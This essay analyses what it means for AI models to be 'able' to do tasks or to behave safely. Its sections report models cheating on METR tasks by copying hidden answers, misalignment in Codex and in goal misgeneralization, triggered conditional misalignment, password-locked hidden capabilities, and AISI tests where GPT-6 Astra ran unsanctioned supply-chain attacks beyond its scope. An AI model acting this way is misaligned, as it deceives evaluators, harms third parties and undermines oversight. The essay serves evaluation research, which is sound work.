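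METR did conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

### Discarding the cheating

In Harding and Sharadin's terms, a model that copies a hidden answer is not trying to do the task, much as a model that outputs 57 on request is not trying to add. We could confirm this by replacing the hidden answer with a wrong one and leaving the task unchanged, since only a model that copies would then change its output. Counting cheating as success therefore gives credit for a coincidence, and counting it as failure wrongly assumes that the model attempted the task.

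Discarding the runs is the treatment closest to step 4 of the protocol, but METR did not identify them in the way that Harding and Sharadin suggest, which is to change the input and see how the output responds. METR usually flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and has several people review them. This method is more practical when each run involves many steps of programming, and it can catch a model copying an answer.

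Discarding also works much better for sums than for long tasks. We can always write more sums, but METR had only a few long tasks, and discarding the cheating runs left it with no data for several of the most informative ones.

The discarded runs may also differ from the rest. Suppose a model completes four of ten long tasks honestly and cheats on the other six. It may have cheated because it could not do those six, so it is able to do only 40% of the tasks. Or it may have been able to do all ten and cheated because that was quicker. The results look the same in both cases. The score is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 100% if the runs with cheating are discarded.

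We could distinguish these cases by running the six tasks again under conditions in which the model makes an honest attempt. Harding and Sharadin's protocol requires this kind of variation, because we learn little about a model's ability from one set of conditions in which it doesn't try. Getting an honest attempt may be feasible, since METR thinks the instructions and exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Removing the hidden answers from the test environment would help too.

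### Later measurements

METR published new measurements in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the abilities that matter to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on programming tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model can do research that requires judgment.

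Critics have also questioned whether the time a task takes people is a good measure of its difficulty for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. He found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for models as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

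The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 10 hours could then really be about 4 hours or 23 hours. But the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's results are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of what any one model is able to do.

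### What behaviour cannot settle

One objection to Harding and Sharadin's account is that several explanations may fit the same outputs. A model that multiplies instead of adding would answer 782 to "What is 23 + 34?". Its output changes when we change 23 to 24 and stays the same when we replace "+" with "plus", so it passes the test of trying to add. We can distinguish it from a model that adds by changing the question to 24 + 33. A model that adds would still answer 57, but one that multiplies would answer 792.

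Harding and Sharadin accept that behavioural evidence alone cannot fully solve this problem. Their test cannot distinguish between two abilities that would produce the same outputs in all conditions, such as understanding a language and tracking which words tend to occur together. They reply that the test is only one way to apply their definition, and that researchers can also look inside a model and alter its internal states to find out what it is computing. For many purposes the difference doesn't matter. If Kevin's rule of thumb gave the right answer for every possible vase, they would say that he is able to detect forgeries by using it.

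The test can also discard mistakes that a model makes while trying to do the task. Suppose a model tries to add on all 200 sums, but is right only 60% of the time and never makes the same mistake twice. It gets 120 sums right. When we reword the questions, it gets 72 of those right again, and these outputs pass the test. The 80 wrong answers all change, so they fail the insensitivity condition and we discard them. The remaining 72 outputs are all correct, so the protocol gives a score of 100% to a model that gets 40% of the sums wrong.

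Harding and Sharadin's definition depends only on the best explanation of an output, so it does not imply this result. If the wrong answers are usually close to the right ones and increase when we use larger numbers, the best explanation is that the model is adding badly. We therefore have to look for a pattern across many outputs before we discard any.

### Prompts that supply the answer

Choosing the best prompt for each model creates another problem, because a prompt can supply the answer. If every sum were preceded by its answer, as in "23 + 34 is 57. What is 23 + 34?", a model that can only copy would get every sum right. Harding and Sharadin reply that their definition excludes such prompts, because the model is repeating a number and not trying to add.

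This reply works only if testers change the supplied answer and leave the sum alone. If the prompt says that 23 + 34 is 61 and the model answers 61, it is copying. If testers instead change the sum to 24 + 34 and their software updates the supplied answer to 58, the copying model answers 58 and passes. Memorised answers are harder to expose, because they come from training texts that the developer may keep secret. Harding and Sharadin suggest giving the model part of a test answer to see whether it completes the rest from memory, but they acknowledge that such tests can miss cases.

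Supplying information on purpose can also show where a model goes wrong. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) applies interventions, like those in Pearl's causal models, to models that take images as well as text. It breaks a task into steps and defines a model's "causal capability" at step X as

*Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 | do(A = a))*

Here X is 1 if the model gets the step right, and A is the information we give it about the earlier steps, which may be nothing, the correct results or false ones. Suppose a model has to add up the prices in a photograph of a receipt, and gets the total right half the time. If it gets 90% right when we give it the correct prices, its main difficulty is reading the photograph. If it gets only 5% right when we give it false prices, it is relying on our figures and ignoring the photograph. This method doesn't require us to judge whether the model is trying, but the results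 depend on whether we divided the task into the right steps.

### A model that never tries

The coma and phobia cases have a counterpart in machine learning. Suppose a developer trained a model so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to try to produce hate speech. Harding and Sharadin think we would want to say that the model had lost the ability, but it may still be true that it would produce hate speech if it tried. The protocol gives no useful answer either, because it would discard every output.

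They suggest borrowing the act conditional analysis from Mandelkern and colleagues and measuring how available an action is by how likely the model is to perform it. On this account, a model is not able to produce hate speech if there is no real chance that it will perform any action that would result in hate speech.

This amendment needs a cut-off, because the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. The amendment also weakens the protection against prompts that supply the answer. If the correct sum is 57 and the prompt contains that number, repeating it is an action that the model is very likely to perform and that gives the right answer. The amended definition would therefore imply that a model that can only copy is able to add. To avoid this, we would have to require that the available action be a way of adding, and then explain what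 makes it one.

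## Could a model that behaved badly have behaved safely?

Suppose a chatbot tells a user to take a dangerous dose of a medicine. If it was unable to give the right dose because it had never learned it, its developers need to make it more competent, perhaps by training it on better medical texts. If it was able to give the right dose but didn't, more medical knowledge won't help, and the developers have to use the test of trying to work out what its output was directed at. For example, it may have been repeating a figure the user had suggested. Making such a model more capable could do harm by making its wrong answers more convincing.

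### Incompetent or misaligned

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, drew this distinction for Codex, a language model that OpenAI trained to write computer programs. If a model fails at a task because it lacks the ability, they call it incompetent. If it has the ability but doesn't do what we want, they call it misaligned. On their more exact definition, a model is misaligned if:

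1. It outputs B where the user would prefer A.
2. It could have output A.
3. It could tell situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

The third condition matters because people sometimes want bad code. A teacher may ask for a program with a mistake for students to find. If a model can't tell the teacher from a programmer who needs working code, it has misunderstood the request and needs to be more competent.

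Chen and colleagues tested Codex on 158 programming problems. Some prompts began with correct solutions to other problems, some began with subtly buggy solutions, and others had no examples. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models.

They attribute this to Codex having learned to produce code that resembles its training data. In that data, careless code usually comes with more careless code, so a model that continues the pattern will add mistakes of its own. They expected the problem to get worse as models became more capable.

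The second condition needs a standard of reliability, because Codex picks its tokens partly at random. On a slightly larger set of 164 problems, it solved 28.8% with one attempt at each, and 70.2% when it had 100 attempts and any success counted. On one problem, a single attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, which gives Codex about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Codex could have solved that problem on its first attempt, but only in the weak sense that it might have succeeded by chance, so it would be strange to call it misaligned for failing.

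### Did the buggy examples disable the model?

On a rival reading, Codex was unable to write good code after the buggy examples. A prompt unlike anything in a model's training may prevent it from using its abilities for as long as the prompt is present. Codex would then be like Ben tied to his chair, and the good code it wrote after correct examples would show only that it had the general ability.

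But subtle bugs are not unusual. Chen and colleagues trained Codex on 159 gigabytes of Python files from public repositories, and public code is full of small mistakes. To test the rival reading, we could give the model examples that are correct but odd, with strange names and layouts. If its code got just as bad, the oddness would probably be to blame. We could also look at the kinds of mistakes it makes. A confused model should make mistakes of every kind, while one that is matching its examples should tend to repeat the mistakes in them, such as stopping a count one step too early.

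The growing gap is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a small model solves 4% of the problems after correct examples and 2% after buggy ones, while a large model solves 30% and 15%. The gap grows from 2 percentage points to 15, but each model loses half its successes, which could happen if the prompt confused them equally. Still, a more capable model should be harder to confuse, so even equal losses count a little against the rival reading.

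### The misleading guide

A model can also have the wrong aim although its developers rewarded only the right behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define this fault using two terms:

- **Capable:** A model is capable of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training a model from scratch. They might change its prompt or train it on a small amount of extra data.
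- **Consistent with a goal:** A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if it already does the corresponding task well there, without any tuning.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal instead of the intended one. The definition doesn't require the model to have desires or represent a goal internally. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional, and the account leaves open whether tuning reveals an ability or adds one.

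In their main example, an agent in a simulated world has to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changes from one round to the next. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. During training, a second character, the guide, visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. The researchers then replace the guide with one that always takes a wrong order. The agent still follows it past every obstacle and keeps losing reward, even though its running score is one of its inputs.

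When the researchers instead turn the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map and does nothing coherent. They count this as a failure of capability. This failure is also less harmful, because an agent that stands still or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1, while the agent with the misleading guide scores well below zero.

The clause about quick tuning doesn't separate these two cases by itself. A line of code that turned the picture the right way up would let the stuck agent do its task again. If that counts as tuning, the stuck agent was capable too. The stuck agent differs because we can't describe its behaviour as pursuing any other goal.

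The agent with the misleading guide may also be less able than it looks. Shah and colleagues list its capabilities as moving around its environment and imitating another character. To do well with a bad guide, it would also have to notice that it was losing reward and find the right order by trial and error. Moving skilfully is no evidence that it can do this. If researchers couldn't quickly tune it to do so, it would lack the capability by Shah and colleagues' definition, and the case would not be goal misgeneralization.

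Another of their examples avoids this doubt. An agent gains reward for collecting apples and loses reward when monsters catch it. It can also collect shields, which protect it but bring no reward. One version of the agent trained only on rounds of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present. In rounds of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. It was plainly able to collect apples, since it collected some throughout. A version that trained on rounds of 100 steps had met situations without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one that trained on the full 200. The first version already had the necessary skill and needed only more varied training to correct its aim.

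### "What's 6?"

Shah and colleagues found a similar fault in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They prompted it to work out expressions such as *x + y − 3* by first asking the user for any unknown values. The prompt contained ten worked examples, each with two unknowns. Gopher also did well on expressions with one or three unknowns. But when they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user had answered "6".

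Gopher could almost certainly do the sum, because it did so correctly a moment later. The prompt had not disabled this ability either, since Gopher's question fitted the pattern of the examples. Its behaviour was consistent with the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

It is less clear whether Gopher also meets the third condition of the Codex definition. Gopher asked suitable questions when there were one, two or three unknowns, which suggests it was tracking them. The prompt also included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. But every example began with a question, so a person who saw only the examples might also conclude that asking first was part of the task.

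### Faults that standard tests miss

Codex and Gopher are now far behind the best models, but similar problems have appeared in later ones. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models they had trained to write insecure code also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Developers can apparently remove it by mixing harmless examples into the training data or by training on them afterwards.

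In *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found that these remedies may only hide the problem. In one experiment, they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. They then asked it pairs of matching questions unrelated to cooking and sampled 100 answers to each.

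None of the model's answers were misaligned when the user complained of being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Similarly, none were misaligned when the user asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% were when the user asked how to make one in the maritime industry.

The effect was larger in models trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary chat. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. But a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when it had to format its answers as Python code. Training a model on 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code did not fully remove the effect either.

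A third remedy, called inoculation prompting, adds to the training prompts a statement that the bad behaviour is acceptable, so that the model doesn't learn to behave that way in general. After this training, statements of a similar form could trigger misaligned answers even if they had the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller but remained when the models trained on their own outputs or on examples that included reasoning.

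The standard results show that these models have a general ability to behave safely in ordinary conversations. They provide little evidence about conversations that resemble the harmful part of the training data, so a developer who saw only these results might wrongly conclude that the models behaved safely.

We can ask again whether the unusual prompts disabled the models. The model trained on recipes did as well as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness, so the training had not damaged it in general. But that test didn't mention fish or the sea, so it doesn't show how those words affect the model. The fishing question itself is better evidence, because the model still answered it acceptably more than 90% of the time.

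### Four verdicts on one answer

When the model gave one of its misaligned answers about the fishing trip, was it able to give a harmless one instead? As in the previous section, we can count only the core function as the model and treat the prompt and the random numbers that pick the tokens as background conditions.

Under the **conditional analysis**, the model was able to give a harmless answer if it would have given one had its output been directed at doing so. It almost certainly would have, because suggesting something to do on a boat is easy, so it counts as able. As with Larry and the red sweets, the analysis leaves out whether the model's output could have been directed that way on this occasion.

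On the **possibility account**, the model was able to behave safely if we hold fixed only the model and the prompt, because there are many possible worlds where different random numbers lead to a harmless answer. If we also hold the random numbers fixed, there are no such worlds, so it was not able to.

The **dependence account** requires the model's own properties to determine the outcome, given the background. The model and the prompt don't determine it, since the same prompt leads to both harmless and misaligned answers. So if the background leaves the random numbers open, it is neither true nor false that the model was able to answer harmlessly. If the background includes the actual numbers, they make the answer misaligned, and the model was not able to answer harmlessly.

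For the **intervention account**, the earlier test for a specific ability changes a state that the system ordinarily varies by itself and leaves its circumstances alone. The core function always does the same thing given the same prompt and random numbers, so it has no such state and fails the test. But if we count the procedure for picking tokens as part of the model, its random numbers become a state that varies from run to run. Giving this larger system the numbers from a harmless run would produce a harmless answer, so it passes.

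| Account | Random numbers left open | Random numbers held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Able | Able |
| Possibility | Able | Not able |
| Dependence | Neither true nor false | Not able |
| Intervention | Able, if picking tokens is part of the model | Not able |

The accounts other than the conditional analysis disagree mainly about whether a random draw can give a model an ability. As with the robot's internal counter, there is good reason to doubt that it can, because the model doesn't control the draw.

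Changing "fishing trip" to "road trip" is a different kind of intervention: it alters the circumstances, as brightening the warehouse lamps does, and reveals a general ability. That may be enough for the developers. Whatever they conclude about the single bad answer, they need to stop references to the sea from changing what the model's answers are directed at. They don't need to teach it what a harmless answer looks like, because it already gives such answers to bored travellers.

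### What do the safe runs prove?

The same question arises when a model that usually behaves safely does something much more serious. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran on OpenAI's models. A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that the real target relies on.

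Each test was a simulated hacking exercise. The model's instructions were to retrieve a hidden piece of text from one computer, and they listed the networks it was allowed to attack. Most runs began with a summary of earlier attempts that had failed. Other language models simulated the results of everything the tested model did, so it couldn't reach any real system. AISI wrote 100 scenarios, ran each one five times and switched off the filters that normally block this kind of activity.

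Nobody asked the models to attack outside software, but GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never did.

Astra did not necessarily behave safely in the other 70.8% of runs. Souly and colleagues report that runs often ended with the model stuck at an early stage of an attack, and that a longer time limit might have produced more complete attacks. In those runs, the model was unable to finish an attack in the time it had, which is no evidence that it was able to hold back.

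The same problem affects the comparison between models. Part of the rise from 0% to 6.3% to 29.2% may only mean that newer models are better at finishing attacks that older ones would also have started. The rise is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the prediction by Chen and colleagues that misalignment would get worse as models became more capable. Souly and colleagues add that Astra mentioned signs of a simulation more often than the older models did, which may also have raised its rate. OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, which could be true of its behaviour overall even if Astra does worse in this kind of exercise.

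The ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to attack in early testing give a clearer comparison. With the original instructions, Astra reached the most serious stage in 26 of 50 runs. AISI then added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, and the number fell to 4 of 49. The model, its hacking skill and the scenarios had not changed. Astra was therefore able to stay within limits in these scenarios, at least when the instructions stated those limits clearly.

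This is strong evidence of a general ability, but it doesn't settle what Astra was able to do in any one of the 26 bad runs, because the extra sentence changed its circumstances. Comparing runs that had the original instructions doesn't settle it either, because another model made up the responses during each run, so Astra could soon face different situations in two runs of the same scenario. When it held back, it may have had less opportunity to misbehave or a more promising legitimate route.

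AISI could isolate the model's contribution by saving a bad run just before the first forbidden step and restarting it many times from that point, with the same instructions and history each time. If Astra held back in most of the restarts, we would have much better evidence that it had been able to hold back in the original run. If it attacked every time, its safe behavior in other runs would be only weak evidence that it could have held back in this one.

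### Could the model tell the difference?

Under the Codex definition, Astra was misaligned only if it could also tell what its users wanted. In its written reasoning, Astra often discussed which targets were allowed, and it sometimes attacked a target after classing it as out of scope. It seems to meet this third condition in those runs. In other runs, it classed the attack as allowed in its reasoning, which might have been an honest mistake about instructions that did not explicitly rule the attack out.

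Astra also asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs of the ten scenarios. It always received the same automated reply, which told it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission. Asking is some evidence that it could tell the action might be unwelcome. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission.

If Astra recognised the simulation, it may have attacked only because nobody could get hurt. Souly and colleagues reply that it would still have broken the rules of the exercise. They also found that it attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and that some of the errors it claimed to find in the simulation did not exist. Its remarks about simulation may therefore have been excuses for the attack rather than its cause.

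AISI ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The 112 runs without such an action are weaker evidence than they seem that Mythos 5 could have behaved safely, because many may have come from other models. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks that the agents could attack, but did not explain how the agents could and could not use their internet access.

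In four other incidents, Anthropic reports, evaluators told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. A model that believed this had no reason to treat a real company's computer differently from a simulated one. To show that the model could have told them apart, investigators would have to find something in the record of the run, such as a reply from a real person, that gave it reason to doubt what the evaluators had said.

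## Does changing a model reveal an ability or add one?

When Chen and colleagues called Codex misaligned, and when Shah and colleagues called an agent capable of a task, they relied partly on what people could get the model to do by changing it. The usual method is fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further on a smaller set of examples after pretraining, its long first stage of training. But with enough examples, they can train a large network to do almost anything that follows a pattern. If success after any amount of training showed an existing ability, nearly every large model would already be able to do nearly all of these things, and Lewis would have been able to speak Finnish because he could have taken lessons.

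Suppose someone unties Ben and he swims out to the child. Untying him taught him nothing, so he must already have known how to swim. If he had needed six weeks of lessons first, his swimming afterwards would not show that he could swim before. Researchers call a change to a model elicitation when it brings out an ability the model already had, and teaching when it adds one. Fine-tuning can do either. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model with a hidden ability and a model without it may do equally badly before tuning, and both may improve with more examples. Higher scores after tuning therefore don't show whether the tuning elicited the ability or taught it.

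### How much training is too much?

In a 2021 post, Beth Barnes, who helped write the Codex definition, counts a model as capable of a task if developers can get it to do the task by fine-tuning it on much less data than they used in pretraining. Shah and colleagues instead compare how long the tuning takes with how long it would take to learn the task from scratch.

Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 10 billion pieces of text. The model gets three-digit sums wrong and also fails at a newly invented operation on pairs of numbers. Testers tune one copy of the model on each task until it gets 80% of new questions right. They then do the same with networks of the same design that start from random weights, without pretraining.

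| Task | Examples the pretrained model needs | Examples a new network needs | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition | 50 | 200,000 | 4,000 times |
| The invented operation | 10,000 | 250,000 | 25 times |

Under the Codex rule, the model was already capable of both tasks, since even 10,000 examples are only a millionth of the pretraining data. It also learned both tasks faster than a new network did. Yet it could hardly perform the invented operation before anyone had defined it. Pretraining must have helped in a more general way, for instance by teaching it to recognise digits and follow the layout of a question.

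Addition benefits from the same general help, so a saving of about 25 times is no evidence that the model could already add, but a saving of 4,000 times is. The two tasks are about equally hard for a new network, so the difference is unlikely to arise because addition is easier to learn. Shah and colleagues' test is therefore more useful when testers can compare the result with a second task that the model cannot have learned before. Otherwise, they have to guess how fast a model must learn for it to count as "quickly". The Codex rule has the same gap, and one participant in the discussion under Barnes's post admits that there is no precise definition of tuning small enough to reveal knowledge without adding any.

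Testers can also look at which new questions the tuned model gets right. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) call an existing capability "strongly relevant" to a task if, after a little tuning, the model can use it to answer correctly across the whole range of cases that the tuning examples came from. They call it "weakly relevant" if the answers are correct on the tuning examples but not across the whole range. A weakly relevant capability might be the ability to recognise a feature that happens to go with the right answer in those examples, as shabbiness went with forgery in Kevin's collection of vases.

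Success on new questions rules out this kind of shortcut, but it doesn't show when the model acquired the ability. After 10,000 examples, the model in the table can apply the invented operation to numbers it has never seen, but it learned the operation during tuning. Success at something the examples could not have taught is much better evidence that the model had the ability before tuning. If none of the 50 sums involved carrying and the tuned model carries correctly, it must have learned to carry before it was tuned.

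### Models with a known ability

To check whether these methods work, researchers need models whose abilities they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models by training them to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to bring out the skill without the password, and compared the results with the model's performance with the password to see how much of its ability each method had recovered.

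On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a whole written solution is more informative and harder to memorise than a single letter.

The skill also came back on problems unlike the examples. In one experiment, the researchers hid a model's skill at both programming and maths, and tuning it on examples from one improved its answers in both. Programming examples are a poor way to teach maths, so this is strong evidence that the tuning brought out something the model had already learned.

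These results may make elicitation look easier than it usually is. The researchers had hidden the skills by fine-tuning, which often makes shallow changes that more fine-tuning can undo. They therefore also trained small models that had the password rule from the beginning. These models had 18 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and had to apply a series of simple functions to four digits. They needed two to four times as many examples to recover the same performance, though the total was still small. Skills that a model fails to show for some other reason could be harder to elicit than skills hidden in either of these ways.

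The experiments also included no models that lacked the ability. They show that a little training is often enough when a model has the ability, but they cannot rule out that it is sometimes enough when a model lacks it.

### Measuring what the training added

Donoway and colleagues try to measure, in bits, how much a model takes from its training examples. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of *p*, its "surprise" at that answer is −log₂ *p* bits. The surprise is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and about 0.1 bits at 93%.

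They call their measure excess description length, or EDL:

*EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L*

Here *n* is the number of training examples, ℓ₁ is the model's surprise at the first answer just before it trains on it, ℓ₂ is its surprise at the second, and so on. *L* is the finished model's average surprise on new questions. The measure adds up how much worse the model predicted the answers during training than it would predict similar answers afterwards.

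Suppose two models each train on 100 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with 1 bit of surprise per answer, and end at 0.1 bits. The first improves after 5 examples, so its total surprise is 5 × 1 + 95 × 0.1 = 14.5 bits. Subtracting the surprise for 100 questions at the final rate, 100 × 0.1 = 10 bits, leaves an EDL of 4.5 bits. The second improves only after 60 examples, so its total is 60 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 64 bits and its EDL is 54 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the second took twelve times as much information from the examples.

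A single example can make a large difference if the model already has the necessary skills. A correct response to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A model that can give all three only needs to learn which one the user wants. By contrast, if the answers in the training set are random, the model may memorise them, but it gets no better at new questions, and the EDL is about zero.

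With elicitation, Donoway and colleagues expect the EDL per example to fall steadily as the training set grows, because the first few examples produce most of the improvement. With teaching, they expect that it may rise at first, since a model may have to meet many parts of a new skill before it can use any of them. The form of the answers can mislead testers. A model that is learning to write "The answer is 57" instead of "57" improves quickly at the start, whether or not it can add, so the researchers advise scoring only the answer itself.

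The researchers also preview an experiment that fills the gap left by the password-locked models. They took a task that a model had to be taught, and first trained the model separately on a skill the task required, such as multiplication. Learning the main task then took between a tenth and a hundredth as much information, and the results took on the pattern of elicitation. Because the researchers had added the skill, they knew it was absent before that training and present afterwards. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports similar patterns in several families of models, on tasks including arithmetic, science questions and multi-step reasoning. It finds that in many cases a few bits from a single example bring out a large part of a model's best performance.

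A related approach limits the size of the change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) trains only a small number of randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 of them closed up to half the gap in score between the pretrained model and a fully tuned one. If the pretrained model scored 20% and the fully tuned one 80%, the partly tuned model would score up to 50%. Training a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of parameters closed 95% of the gap. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can hold no more than about 400 letters of plain text, far too little to contain instructions for most of what a language model does.

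All these measurements depend on the training method as well as on the model. A method that learns slowly gives a higher EDL, so comparisons are fair only if the method stays the same. So far, the theory covers only training on examples with correct answers, not training by reward, which developers use heavily.

### When a small change adds something

Even a tiny change can give a system an ability it lacked. Lowering the delivery robot's braking threshold changes one number, but it shows only what a modified robot could have done. If every small enough change counted as elicitation, we would have to say that the unmodified robot was able to stop.

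We can avoid this by being more exact about which ability we mean. The new threshold didn't improve the detector or the brakes. If trolleys in dim light score 0.6 and an empty aisle scores 0.1, the detector could already tell them apart, and the engineer's change reveals that. But a score of 0.6 didn't trigger the brakes before, and the engineer's change added that connection. Likewise, when a small amount of tuning is enough to produce an ability, it shows that the model already had most of the parts, but not that they were connected.

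One way to tell whether tuning revealed an ability or added one is to look for a prompt that has the same effect, since a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability only if some reasonable prompt elicits it, and they exclude prompts that supply the skill, such as a French–English dictionary in a test of translation. Their definition leaves out abilities that would appear only after light tuning. That is appropriate for a model that the public can only prompt. If anyone can download and tune the model, those abilities matter just as much, and a developer assessing the risks has little reason to care whether tuning on fifty examples would reveal a dangerous skill or complete it.

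### Changing a model's internal states

Researchers can also leave the parameters alone and change the numbers a model computes between its input and output. These internal states vary with the input, so changing them is closer to switching on the robot's cautious mode than to rewriting its program.

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small picture-generating models on images of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. They tested whether the models could produce small blue circles, which were not in the training data. They saved copies of each model throughout training and gave every copy an ordinary prompt for a small blue circle. They also tried strengthening the parts of each copy's internal state that corresponded to "small" and "blue".

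With ordinary prompts, some models succeeded nearly every time after about 8,000 steps of training, and others never learned to. With the internal changes, all of them succeeded from about 6,000 steps. Prompts that asked for a stronger blue than any in the training data began to work at about the same point.

The researchers put the "blue" in themselves, but that alone does not explain the result, because the same changes did not produce small blue circles in copies from before about 6,000 steps. Something in the models must have changed around then that let them use size and colour separately. Park and colleagues also took the part that processes the prompt from a finished model and put it into earlier copies of the same model. Ordinary prompts then produced small blue circles from about the same point in training as the internal changes did. This suggests that the models first learned to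 draw small blue circles, and spent the remaining steps learning to connect the prompt to that skill.

The results were similar with photographs of faces. One model had never seen a picture labelled as a woman in a hat. When the researchers asked for one, it still produced women without hats after 2 million training steps, but changing its internal states produced women in hats from about 500,000 steps. Most of the evidence comes from coloured shapes, though, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that real concepts are often related in more complicated ways than size and colour.

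The model that draws faces gets a mixed result on the test for specific abilities. Its internal states vary with every prompt, which counts in its favour. It also had the machinery for drawing women in hats. But as far as the researchers could tell, no ordinary prompt ever put it in the state they created, so its users had no way to make it produce those drawings.

An internal change can also produce a behaviour through a mechanism that the model never normally uses. Suppose the delivery robot's program computes two numbers, U and V. U is high whenever a trolley is in view, but nothing else in the program reads it. V would make the robot brake if it were high, but in normal running it is always zero. An engineer who doesn't know this finds that the sum U + V rises and falls with the presence of trolleys. When she raises both numbers a little, the robot brakes. The sum tracks trolleys only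 because of U, and raising it causes braking only because of V, so she would be wrong to conclude that the robot normally uses this signal to stop for trolleys.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 that this can happen in language models when researchers change a selected part of an internal state. This is a serious problem for finding out how a model normally works. It also means that a successful internal change is weak evidence of ability until researchers have checked the route. They can test whether ordinary inputs ever produce the state they created, and whether blocking the pathway makes the model worse at the task. The robot fails both checks because V is never high in normal use and blocking it makes no difference, so raising V is much like sending a radio signal straight to the brakes.

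### Would and could

Changing a model's internals can also change what it would do without changing its abilities. Astra sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a simulation. Suppose testers found the internal pattern that goes with such remarks and suppressed it, and the model then attacked forbidden targets in 50% of runs instead of 30%. Suppressing the pattern is very unlikely to have given the model new hacking skills, so it could presumably already carry out the extra attacks and only became more likely to do so.

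The same result would also mean that the safe runs show only that the model was able to hold back when it recognised a test, not that it would, or even could, hold back when it took the situation to be real. But disturbing a model's internal states at all may make it behave erratically. Before drawing either conclusion, the testers should therefore also suppress unrelated patterns of the same size and see whether the attacks increase by as much.

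If suppressing the pattern made no difference, the model might behave the same way whether or not it recognises a test. Or the testers might have suppressed the wrong pattern, so that the model still recognised tests.

### When nothing works

A failed attempt at elicitation shows only that one method did not work. Another set of examples or a change to the model's internals might work, and Greenblatt and colleagues note that there may always be a better prompt that nobody has found.

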